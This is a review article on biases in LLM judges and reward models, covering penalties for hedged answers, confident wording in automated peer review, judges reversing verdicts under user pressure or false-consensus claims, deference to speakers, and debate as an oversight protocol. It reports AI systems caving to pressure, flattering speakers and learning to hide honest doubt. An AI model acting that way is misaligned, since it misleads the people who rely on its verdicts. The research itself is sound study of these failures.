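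Hedges mainly made Llama-3-8B a stricter judge. In signal detection terms, its criterion (c) rose from −0.86 to 0.60, while its sensitivity (d'), or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.56 to 1.08. Hedges raised GPT-4o's criterion by 0.55 and lowered its sensitivity by 0.53.

"I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "Seems unlikely" make up about 21% of the sampled hedges, and they do more than express doubt. A judge that rejects an answer containing one of them may be treating it as a refusal or a denial, which is a more reasonable mistake than penalizing "I'm not sure".

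In the instruction-following part, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
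| No marker | No marker | 77.0% | 77.3% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| No marker | Hedged | 94.1% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Firm | No marker | 67.4% | 70.4% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Firm | 52.2% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | No marker | 46.8% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

All five judges did worst when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was stated plainly. They did better when the wrong answer claimed certainty, so adding "I am certain" made an answer less convincing to them than stating it plainly. The judges favored plain statements most, emphatic certainty next and doubt least.

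The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers but not to GPT-3.5-turbo's, GPT-4o's win rate fell to 22.8%.

Human judges seem to have been less affected. Nine annotators judged 100 of the question-answering items, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no markers, 87.3% with firm markers and 87.0% with hedges. The sample is large enough to reveal a drop like GPT-4o's, which works out at about 15 points of accuracy on GPT-4's answers, but too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The annotators also had a reference answer, so the test doesn't measure how people react to hedges when they have to judge the content themselves.

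Lee and colleagues tried two prompt changes with Llama-3-70B, and neither worked reliably. When the judge compared two answers, asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss caused by hedging the right one from 16.5 points to 7.7. But in question answering, the same change raised the loss on right answers from 3.0 points to 13.6. Warning the judge that the markers might be deceptive made little difference in either task.

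The effect sizes in EMBER come from 2024 versions of the judges, which developers have since replaced. Two 2026 studies tested newer or different judges, and their results conflict on whether a hedge matters when the judge sees one answer at a time.

### A bias that decides ties

Datta and Baitalik expected EMBER's finding to hold in other languages. They wrote short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), each in a direct and a hedged version. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always had a reference answer.

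Datta and Baitalik's pilot used five questions, which gave 80 answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of the 20 right answers in direct wording (95%) and 12 of the 20 hedged ones (60%). When they read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks for faults such as mislabelled languages and wrong answers that contained the right one, and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers.

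The penalty disappeared. GPT-4o-mini judged 99.8% of the answers correctly, accepting 99.84% of the direct right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors came from a question on which the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon". Datta and Baitalik attribute the pilot result largely to the faulty templates. This is plausible, but they also changed the questions, and the pilot's five questions were too few to establish a penalty.

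The same judge behaved very differently when it compared two answers and could choose either one or declare a tie:

| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, direct wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge picked the direct one over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, even though it could declare a tie and did so for most pairs of wrong answers. But a direct wrong answer beat a hedged right one in only 2 of 1,280 comparisons.

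A simple model explains how one bias can produce both results. Suppose that the judge gives each answer a score for its content, adds a bonus b for direct wording, and picks the higher total. Let q be the difference in content score between a right and a wrong answer, and let the comparison include some random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the direct answer wins is then:

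- Φ(b) when both answers are right
- Φ(b − q) when the direct answer is wrong and the hedged one is right

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A win rate of 99.7% in the first case gives a b of about 2.7, and a win rate of 0.16% in the second gives a q of about 5.7. The content of a right answer (q) therefore counts about twice as much as the bonus (b), so the bonus decides the outcome only when the content doesn't favor either answer.

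The model is too simple to fit all the data. If the bonus were constant, the direct answer should also win when both answers are wrong, but the judge usually declared a tie. The model is still useful for predicting results on harder questions. Here the judge had a reference answer and only a short fact to check, so the difference in content was about as clear as it can be. If a harder question halved q, the model predicts that the direct wrong answer would win nearly half the time.

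EMBER's pairwise results, obtained without reference answers, fit this prediction. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 30.2 points for Llama-3-8B, the least accurate judge without markers, and by 5.0 points for GPT-4o, the most accurate. The drops for the other three judges fell in between and were smaller for the more accurate judges.

Datta and Baitalik tested only GPT-4o-mini, on one kind of task. They describe the result as a preference about the format of short factual answers, not a general bias against hedging. The direct answers were also shorter and closer in form to the reference, so GPT-4o-mini may have favored them for that resemblance rather than for their confidence.

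### Peer review, where content rarely settles the score

A reviewer of a scientific paper has no reference answer and gives a graded score, so wording can affect the result more. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Style Over Substance?* (October 2026) with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. They had Claude Opus 5 write a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each paper and instructed it to keep every claim, number and citation.

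The high-confidence and low-confidence versions differed much more in hedges than in boosters. The high-confidence versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, and the low-confidence versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. The originals had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters, so the comparison is mainly between ordinary academic prose and very heavily hedged prose.

Six models reviewed the papers one version at a time and rated them from 1 to 10:

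| Reviewer | High version scored higher | Low version scored higher | Mean: original | Mean: high | Mean: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

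All six reviewers favoured the high-confidence version, each by a statistically significant margin. Most of the differences in mean score are smaller than the random variation between repeated reviews of one paper, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the steadiest models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They are detectable because they are in the same direction across hundreds of papers.

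A small shift in score can still change whether a paper is accepted if the paper is near the threshold. When the threshold was a score above 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the high-confidence version of 21.0% of papers and only the low-confidence version of 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost always made the same decision on both versions, because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold.

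Rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Opus 5 rewrite the papers in styles associated with native and non-native English speakers, and no reviewer's overall scores differed significantly between those versions. The effect didn't depend on detailed instructions either, since Sonnet 4.6 showed it just as strongly with shorter prompts. Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference of the six, even though it agreed with human reviewers' scores more closely than the human reviewers agreed with each other. A developer who validates a judge only by its agreement with people could therefore miss the bias.

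To separate doubt from certainty, Macharla Vasu and colleagues added or removed hedges and boosters with automatic word-level edits, and gave the results to three of the reviewers. Each cell shows how often the edited version scored higher, followed by how often the unedited version did:

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the high version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
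| Boosters removed from the high version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Boosters added to the low version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

All three reviewers gave lower scores when hedges were added. Removing boosters significantly changed only Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding them to the hedged version lowered its scores. This agrees with EMBER, where claims of certainty didn't help either.

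Both edits that inserted words lowered the scores, but automatic insertion can produce clumsy sentences, especially when it puts a booster next to a hedge. The ablations alone therefore can't rule out that the reviewers were partly reacting to awkward prose. The full low-confidence versions are better evidence because Opus 5 wrote them as fluent text, and they scored lower than the originals with all six reviewers. The high-confidence versions scored higher than the originals only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, and significantly lower with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

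The content also may not have stayed the same. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the high-confidence versions scored 0.965 out of 1 and the low-confidence versions scored 0.895, or 0.935 after the researchers removed hedges and boosters. In science, a hedge is often part of the claim, because "the method may improve accuracy" asserts less than "the method improves accuracy". A reviewer could reasonably think less of a paper whose authors seem to doubt their own results. That is a weaker justification for the reviewers' preference here, because all six gave the high-confidence versions better marks for evidence, as well as for soundness and significance, even though the reported data didn't change.

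These results suggest that confident wording can affect a judge even when it scores answers one at a time. Hedges didn't change GPT-4o-mini's verdicts when a reference answer made the verdict obvious. The peer reviewers had no reference answer and had to weigh many considerations, and the wording shifted their scores.

### Do reward models teach the preference?

A common explanation for this bias is that models learn it from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident wording, the reward model could learn that preference and pass it on to the language model, which developers may then use as a judge.

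The evidence about human annotators is the weakest part of this chain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four datasets used to train a reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The annotators therefore showed a small bias against doubt but none in favour of certainty. The answers were not matched for content, so annotators may have rejected some of the hedged ones because they were worse.

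Reward models show the bias much more clearly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, one open reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 to phrases of certainty and −1.86 to phrases of doubt. The order of preference is the same as in EMBER. The scored responses contained only the opening phrase and no answer, so differences in content can't explain the gap.

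*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and four newer ones, including the top model on RewardBench 2, on complete answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. It compared the wording "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This is the strongest direct evidence that current reward models penalise expressions of doubt, although it rests on a single hedging phrase.

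Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model computed its score. After the change, each model favoured direct wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, and hedged wording where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently had some information about when doubt was appropriate that their original scores didn't reflect.

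Fein and colleagues did not test whether the bias reaches the trained language model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closest to answering that question in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using numerical confidence instead of hedging phrases. They gave identical responses a confidence score of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10, and the reward models consistently favoured the high scores, even on poor responses.

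They then trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated. In another run, they first fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The resulting models were better calibrated and about as accurate. They were also better calibrated than models trained on the same prompts with the unmodified reward model, so the improvement came from the reward and not just from practice at stating confidence. This is good causal evidence that the reward affects how much confidence a model expresses, at least for numerical scores in small models from 2024.

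None of these experiments shows that RLHF makes a model penalise doubt when it acts as a judge. Showing this would require having the same model judge hedged and direct answers before and after preference training. A judge could also have learned to penalise hedging from ordinary training text. Preference training is a plausible cause of the bias in LLM judges, but there is direct evidence for this cause only in reward models.

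### How a judge can teach a model to hide doubt

A judge's bias toward confident wording matters most when its verdicts are used as training data. Each time the judge picks a direct answer over an equally correct hedged one, as GPT-4o-mini almost always did, it produces an example that trains another model not to hedge.

Pointwise verdicts can create the same incentive. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and GPT-4o accepts answers at the rates measured in EMBER. A plain answer would be accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.927 + 0.7 × 0.179, or about 40%, and a hedged answer with probability 0.3 × 0.737 + 0.7 × 0.114, or about 30%. All five EMBER judges accepted hedged answers less often whether they were right or wrong, so a model would maximize its acceptance rate by never hedging, however likely it is to be wrong. None of these studies trained a model on such verdicts, so the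 size of the effect in practice is unknown.

A model that learns to drop its hedges would stop prompting people to check the answers most likely to be wrong. In an experiment described in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw only the opening of an AI system's answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

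Making judges ignore hedges would remove the penalty but give models no reason to express doubt honestly. Fein and colleagues propose a stricter standard for a reward r, where C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one and U marks added uncertainty:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Under this standard, a hedge slightly lowers the score of a right answer and slightly raises the score of a wrong one, so hedging helps only when the model is unsure enough. Leng and colleagues built a similar incentive into a second version of PPO, which needs no change to the reward model. This version scores the answer without its confidence statement and compares that score with a running average. High stated confidence then raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. Models trained this way were also better calibrated than those trained with ordinary PPO and had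 comparable accuracy.

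## Do LLM judges accept confident wrong answers over correct ones?

LLM judges sometimes choose a forcefully argued wrong answer over a plainly stated correct one, and they often abandon a correct verdict when someone objects to it. It is much less clear that confidence is the reason, because the experiments also changed the arguments, the source of the claim, or the number of times someone pressed the judge. The best evidence that confidence itself matters still comes from tests like EMBER, which change an answer's wording but keep its content.

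### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) staged one-round debates over TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. One model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully, with emotional language and no hint of doubt. A judge then read both texts in random order, picked the one it considered correct and rated its certainty from 1 to 5. They used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Qwen and Phi families. In each run, a single family filled all three roles.

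The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also introduced a confidence-weighted version, CW-POR, which counts each verdict in proportion to the judge's confidence, c:

CW-POR = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

To get c, they divided the judge's rating by 5 and multiplied it by an internal confidence score. That score was the larger share of the probability that the model split between "Answer A" and "Answer B" as the final verdict. A rating of 4 with an internal score of 0.92 gives c = 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The internal score comes from a separate prompt, so it could in principle favour the answer that the judge had rejected.

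Suppose a judge picks the falsehood on 30 of 100 questions. If its average confidence is 0.5 on those errors and 0.8 on its correct verdicts, CW-POR is 15 / (15 + 56), or about 21%. If the two averages are swapped, it is 24 / (24 + 35), or about 41%. If the judge is equally confident in every verdict, CW-POR is 30%, whether that confidence is 0.5 or 0.9. CW-POR therefore reflects how confident a judge is in its errors relative to its correct verdicts, but not how confident it is overall. Readers also need the error rate, because a CW-POR of 21% could also come from a judge that makes 21 errors and is as confident in them as in its correct verdicts.

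Agarwal and Khanna repeated the debates at ten different length limits, from 30 to 300 words, and plotted the rates without printing exact figures. For most models, CW-POR was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above that range, it rose again for Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, and returned to higher levels at 300 words for the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little detail and very long ones expose it to more rhetoric. But both sides always had the same limit, so the results can't show whether longer false answers became more convincing or longer correct ones became less so.

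The larger problem is that the forceful speaker was always wrong and the neutral speaker was always right. To isolate tone, the experiment would also need pairs in which both speakers were neutral, both were forceful, or only the correct one was forceful. Without the neutral pairs, we can't tell how many errors would have happened regardless of tone. For example, one question asks for the full name of a historic Spanish football club called "Real", with a white and black kit. The correct answer is Real Union, and the forceful speaker argues for Real Madrid. A small model may choose Real Madrid simply because it has never learned about Real Union.

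The forceful tone could have made the judges less likely to choose the falsehoods. EMBER's judges did better when the wrong answer claimed certainty, and this experiment has no comparison that would reveal such an effect. The persuasive model also wrote its own case for the falsehood, so the two sides differed in their reasons as well as their tone. The results show that small models can pick a falsehood after reading a correct explanation, sometimes with high confidence, but the experiment doesn't measure whether they defer to confidence.

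### The same claim as a statement and as a speaker's words

Attributing a claim to someone can also make it more or less credible. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same question and answer in two formats. In the statement format, judges read a statement that the given answer was the correct answer to the question, and judged whether the statement was correct. In the speaker format, they read a dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the answer, and judged whether Speaker 2 was correct. The study tested a right and a wrong answer to each question in both formats.

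The January 2026 preprint includes 3,244 items, made up of nine question-and-answer sets on subjects from medicine to everyday advice, plus 280 Reddit conversations. To calculate its Dialogic Deference Score (DDS), you measure how much a judge's accuracy changes from the statement format to the speaker format, then subtract the change on wrong answers from the change on right ones. Suppose a judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on right answers and falls from 80% to 65% on wrong ones. Its average accuracy stays at 70%, but its DDS is 15 − (−15) = +30.

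The score is easier to interpret in terms of acceptance. If H is the share of right answers the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

DDS = (change in H) + (change in F)

change in average accuracy = [(change in H) − (change in F)] / 2

Half the DDS is therefore the average change in how often the judge accepts an answer. A positive score means that the judge became more lenient towards speakers, and a negative one that it became stricter. These are the results for the four models, with changes in percentage points:

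| Judge | DDS | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy, statement to speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +33.8 | +15.8 | +18.0 | 60.4% to 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +29.5 | +13.7 | +15.7 | 62.4% to 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +9.0 | +3.5 | +5.5 | 63.6% to 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 69.6% to 67.6% |

Qwen's average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but it accepted answers about 17 points more often when a speaker gave them. GPT-4o seems unaffected overall only because large shifts in different domains cancelled out. Its DDS was −53 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and −47 on competition mathematics, but +58 on the Reddit conversations. The two smaller open models had positive scores in all three domains, with Gemma at +27 and Qwen at +33 on GPQA. GPT-4o-mini's GPQA score of −3 was indistinguishable from zero. All four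 models became more lenient on everyday social reasoning and advice.

Judges answer a slightly different question in each format. For example, one judge rejected the statement that "digging" was the correct answer to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, calling it overly simplistic, but accepted the same answer when Speaker 2 gave it. A judge could reasonably hold "the correct answer" to a stricter standard than a reply in conversation, so some of the measured deference may come from the task's wording.

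The Reddit conversations came from a forum where people post an argument they had with someone and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues wrote a verdict on the other person, "Speaker 1 is overreacting" or its opposite, and presented it either as a bare statement or as the poster's own claim. Every model had its highest DDS on these conversations, from +31 for GPT-4o-mini to about +87 for Gemma. Gemma accepted the verdict more often when it was attributed to the poster, by 31 points when the verdict matched the reference label and by 55 points when it didn't.

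The labels are weak because Rabbani and colleagues took the forum's verdict on the poster and assumed the opposite applied to the other person. This doesn't affect the DDS, which adds the changes in acceptance for both versions of the verdict and so is the same whichever one is labeled correct.

In a reversed test, where the other person judged the poster, the scores were between −57 and −69. A general reluctance to contradict speakers should have produced positive scores in both directions, so the Reddit result is harder to attribute to deference to speakers in general. Rabbani and colleagues explain the reversal by the poster's account of the conflict, which favours the poster. The judges apparently responded to whose side the speaker was on, not just to the presence of a speaker.

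Rabbani and colleagues also tested different speaker labels with GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. With the default label, "Speaker 2", the DDS was 28.0. It rose by 1.5 points when the speaker was a "User" and fell by 16.2 when it was an "LLM". Names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity had smaller effects. They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with another AI system. But "User" and "Speaker 2" gave nearly the same score, so almost all of the 17.7-point difference between "User" and "LLM" came from the "LLM" label. The judge may expect AI systems to be less reliable. Even with that label, its DDS was about 12, so it was still more lenient towards the speaker than towards the statement.

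The judges' written explanations suggest several reasons why their verdicts changed. Rabbani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,410 changed verdicts by their main cause. In 1,910 of these, the judge wrongly accepted a speaker's claim. Among those, the judge mainly validated the speaker's feelings or situation in 27%, accepted the claim because the speaker had asserted it in 10%, and contradicted itself in 29%, for example by acknowledging a flaw and then endorsing the answer. These explanations are weak evidence of cause because a model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, as Batra and colleagues found in debates.

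Attempts to fix the problem tended to overcorrect. On the nine question sets, telling Qwen to be honest lowered its DDS by 23.4 points without improving accuracy. Fine-tuning it on consistent judgements lowered its DDS by 24.1 points and raised its accuracy on speakers' claims by 22.0 points. Each method made Qwen too strict on three of the sets, and on Reddit the fine-tuned model agreed with everything. Rabbani and colleagues compared the treated model's verdicts on speakers with the untreated model's verdicts on statements, so the lower scores don't show that the treated model judges both formats alike.

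The version Rabbani and colleagues published at ACL in July 2026 adds a fifth model. Across models, the DDS averages 15.9 points in absolute value. This is good evidence that attribution changes verdicts, at least in the models tested. The main comparison didn't vary how sure the speaker sounded, so it doesn't show an effect of confidence.

### What happens when someone objects

A judge that gives the right verdict may still abandon it under pressure. *Jagged Judges*, published by Meta researchers in August 2026, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 judging tasks covering safety, toxicity, detection of AI-written text, and political answers. Each task used either a two-way verdict or a score from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded each model's initial verdict and counted later changes, ignoring score changes of less than two points.

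They first measured how often verdicts changed when the judge received no new information. They repeated the same prompt, added an irrelevant random string, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average. The researchers then had a simulated user dispute the verdict for up to ten turns. The user expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or falsely claimed that other reviewers disagreed. In one version, the user cycled through all four objections, and in another, a second LLM adapted each objection to the conversation. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed:

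| Objection | Two-way, after 1 turn | Two-way, after 10 turns | Five-point, after 1 turn | Five-point, after 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four in turn | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

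After ten turns, mild doubt had changed about as many verdicts as a counterargument had, so much of the effect of the simpler objections seems to come from the challenge itself rather than the quality of the reasons. Among the scripted objections, false consensus had the largest effect, but it relies on a claim that others agree rather than a display of confidence. The adaptive persuader had changed the most verdicts by the end, but it combined new arguments with repeated pressure, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

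The paper's headline figures are higher, with verdicts changing 25–71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62–91% with an adaptive persuader. The first range matches the averages for individual two-way tasks under false consensus. The second counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. A single persuader changed about half of the verdicts.

The researchers also chose difficult cases. When they repeated one two-way safety task with a random sample, false consensus changed 16.3% of verdicts instead of 29.0%, and the other scripted objections were less effective too. The adaptive persuaders did just as well on the random sample, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%.

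A judge's stability without pressure poorly predicted its stability under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its verdicts in the tests that added no information, the lowest rate of the nine, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. A developer who checks a judge by asking the same question several times would miss this weakness.

### Do the changes make verdicts worse?

On the five datasets with reference labels, 56–63% of verdict changes under the scripted objections were away from the label, compared with 70% under the adaptive persuader. If a judge choosing between two verdicts changed half of its decisions, and 70% of those changes were away from the label, its accuracy would fall by 20 percentage points.

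These shares don't show that the judges responded more readily to bad objections than to good ones. The simulated user always argued against the judge's current verdict, so a judge that was usually right mostly heard objections to correct verdicts. For two-way verdicts, let a be the judge's initial accuracy, and let h and k be the rates at which it drops right and wrong verdicts. The share of changes that introduce an error is:

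a × h / [a × h + (1 − a) × k]

Suppose that 60% of a judge's changes introduce an error. If the judge started with 60% accuracy, it was equally likely to drop a right verdict and a wrong one after an objection. If it started with 80% accuracy, it dropped wrong verdicts at about 2.7 times the rate of right ones. This would show some ability to recognize a valid objection, even though the judge's accuracy fell.

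Moderation appeals would probably involve a different mix of right and wrong decisions, because people have a reason to contest only the decisions that go against them. The effect on the judge's accuracy depends on how many of the contested decisions were wrong and how much more readily the judge reverses those than the right ones.

### Why disagreement among judges predicts instability

The researchers looked for an inexpensive way to identify verdicts that would change under pressure. The best predictor was the size of the majority among the nine judges' initial verdicts. Its rank correlation with the rate of change had an average magnitude of 0.59 across tasks and types of pressure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All 84 correlations were negative, meaning that verdicts tended to change less often when the initial majority was larger. Repeating the same prompt to one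 judge was less predictive (0.42), as was swapping the order of the arguments (0.37).

A plausible explanation from signal detection theory is that a small push can reverse a judge's verdict when the evidence is close to its threshold. Asking the same judge again under nearly identical conditions may not show how close the case was, because the evidence and the threshold barely change. Different judges weigh the evidence differently and have different thresholds, so they are more likely to split when a case is close. This explanation fits Huang and Zhang's finding that contradiction moved models most on stories where the models' own repeated answers were divided.

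The nine models came from four companies and may share training data and make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. Their agreement can still help a developer decide which cases to send to a person.

On the same safety task, with two-way verdicts, false consensus changed 37.0% of the judges' verdicts where human annotators had split, compared with 26.6% where they had been unanimous. Some of the cases that split the annotators may have no clear right answer, so a change counted as harmful because it moves away from the label may be a move from one defensible verdict to another.

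## Does a structured debate protect the judge?

A debate can protect a judge from a confident falsehood if the opponent offers something the judge can check and the judge does check it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one debater insists that 51 is prime, the other can point out that 3 times 17 is 51, and the judge can do the multiplication instead of relying on who sounds surer. Both debaters also have the same reason to sound sure, unlike in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, where only the falsehood had a forceful advocate. If they sound equally sure whichever side is right, a sensible judge ignores their confidence.

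Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing case. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer to argue for half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

### When the opponent can quote the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. The judge had to answer a question about the story by choosing between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with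 a limit of 900 words, so the debate judges didn't simply have more to read. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges got 22% of questions wrong in consultancy and 12% in debate. Adding an opponent helped model judges more, because a lone consultant had barely helped them. Khan and colleagues trained the human judges and then selected 21 from a group of 30, so untrained judges might do worse.

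Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model considered most convincing. More persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy, but more persuasive debaters raised it. To explain the difference, they rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, with separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Suppose that a debater's rating is A points higher when it defends the right answer. If it debates a copy of itself, the scale predicts that the judge will pick the right answer with probability:

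1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An advantage of zero means the judge is right 50% of the time, and an advantage of 200 points means about 76%. The advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Among consultants, greater persuasiveness helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

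The quotations probably provided much of the judge's protection. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the correct debater had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations. The protection therefore depended on how well the honest debater found and presented the evidence.

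### People gained more than models

A team centred on the University of Buenos Aires tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the extended version of a NeurIPS 2026 paper. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing claims for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

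One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater argued that the US ban had restricted a real market, because Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The second argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Both sounded confident, so a reader would need to have heard of Concorde to settle the question.

The main comparison involved 172 people, each of whom chose a claim and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange:

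| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong claim to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds and raised confidence more, but 16 people switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one. Deference to the consultant would produce this near-even split, since the consultant was equally likely to defend either claim.

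The gain from debate is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The debate group started with unusually low accuracy, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance. Two further groups read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain is significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three debate groups was about 10 points.

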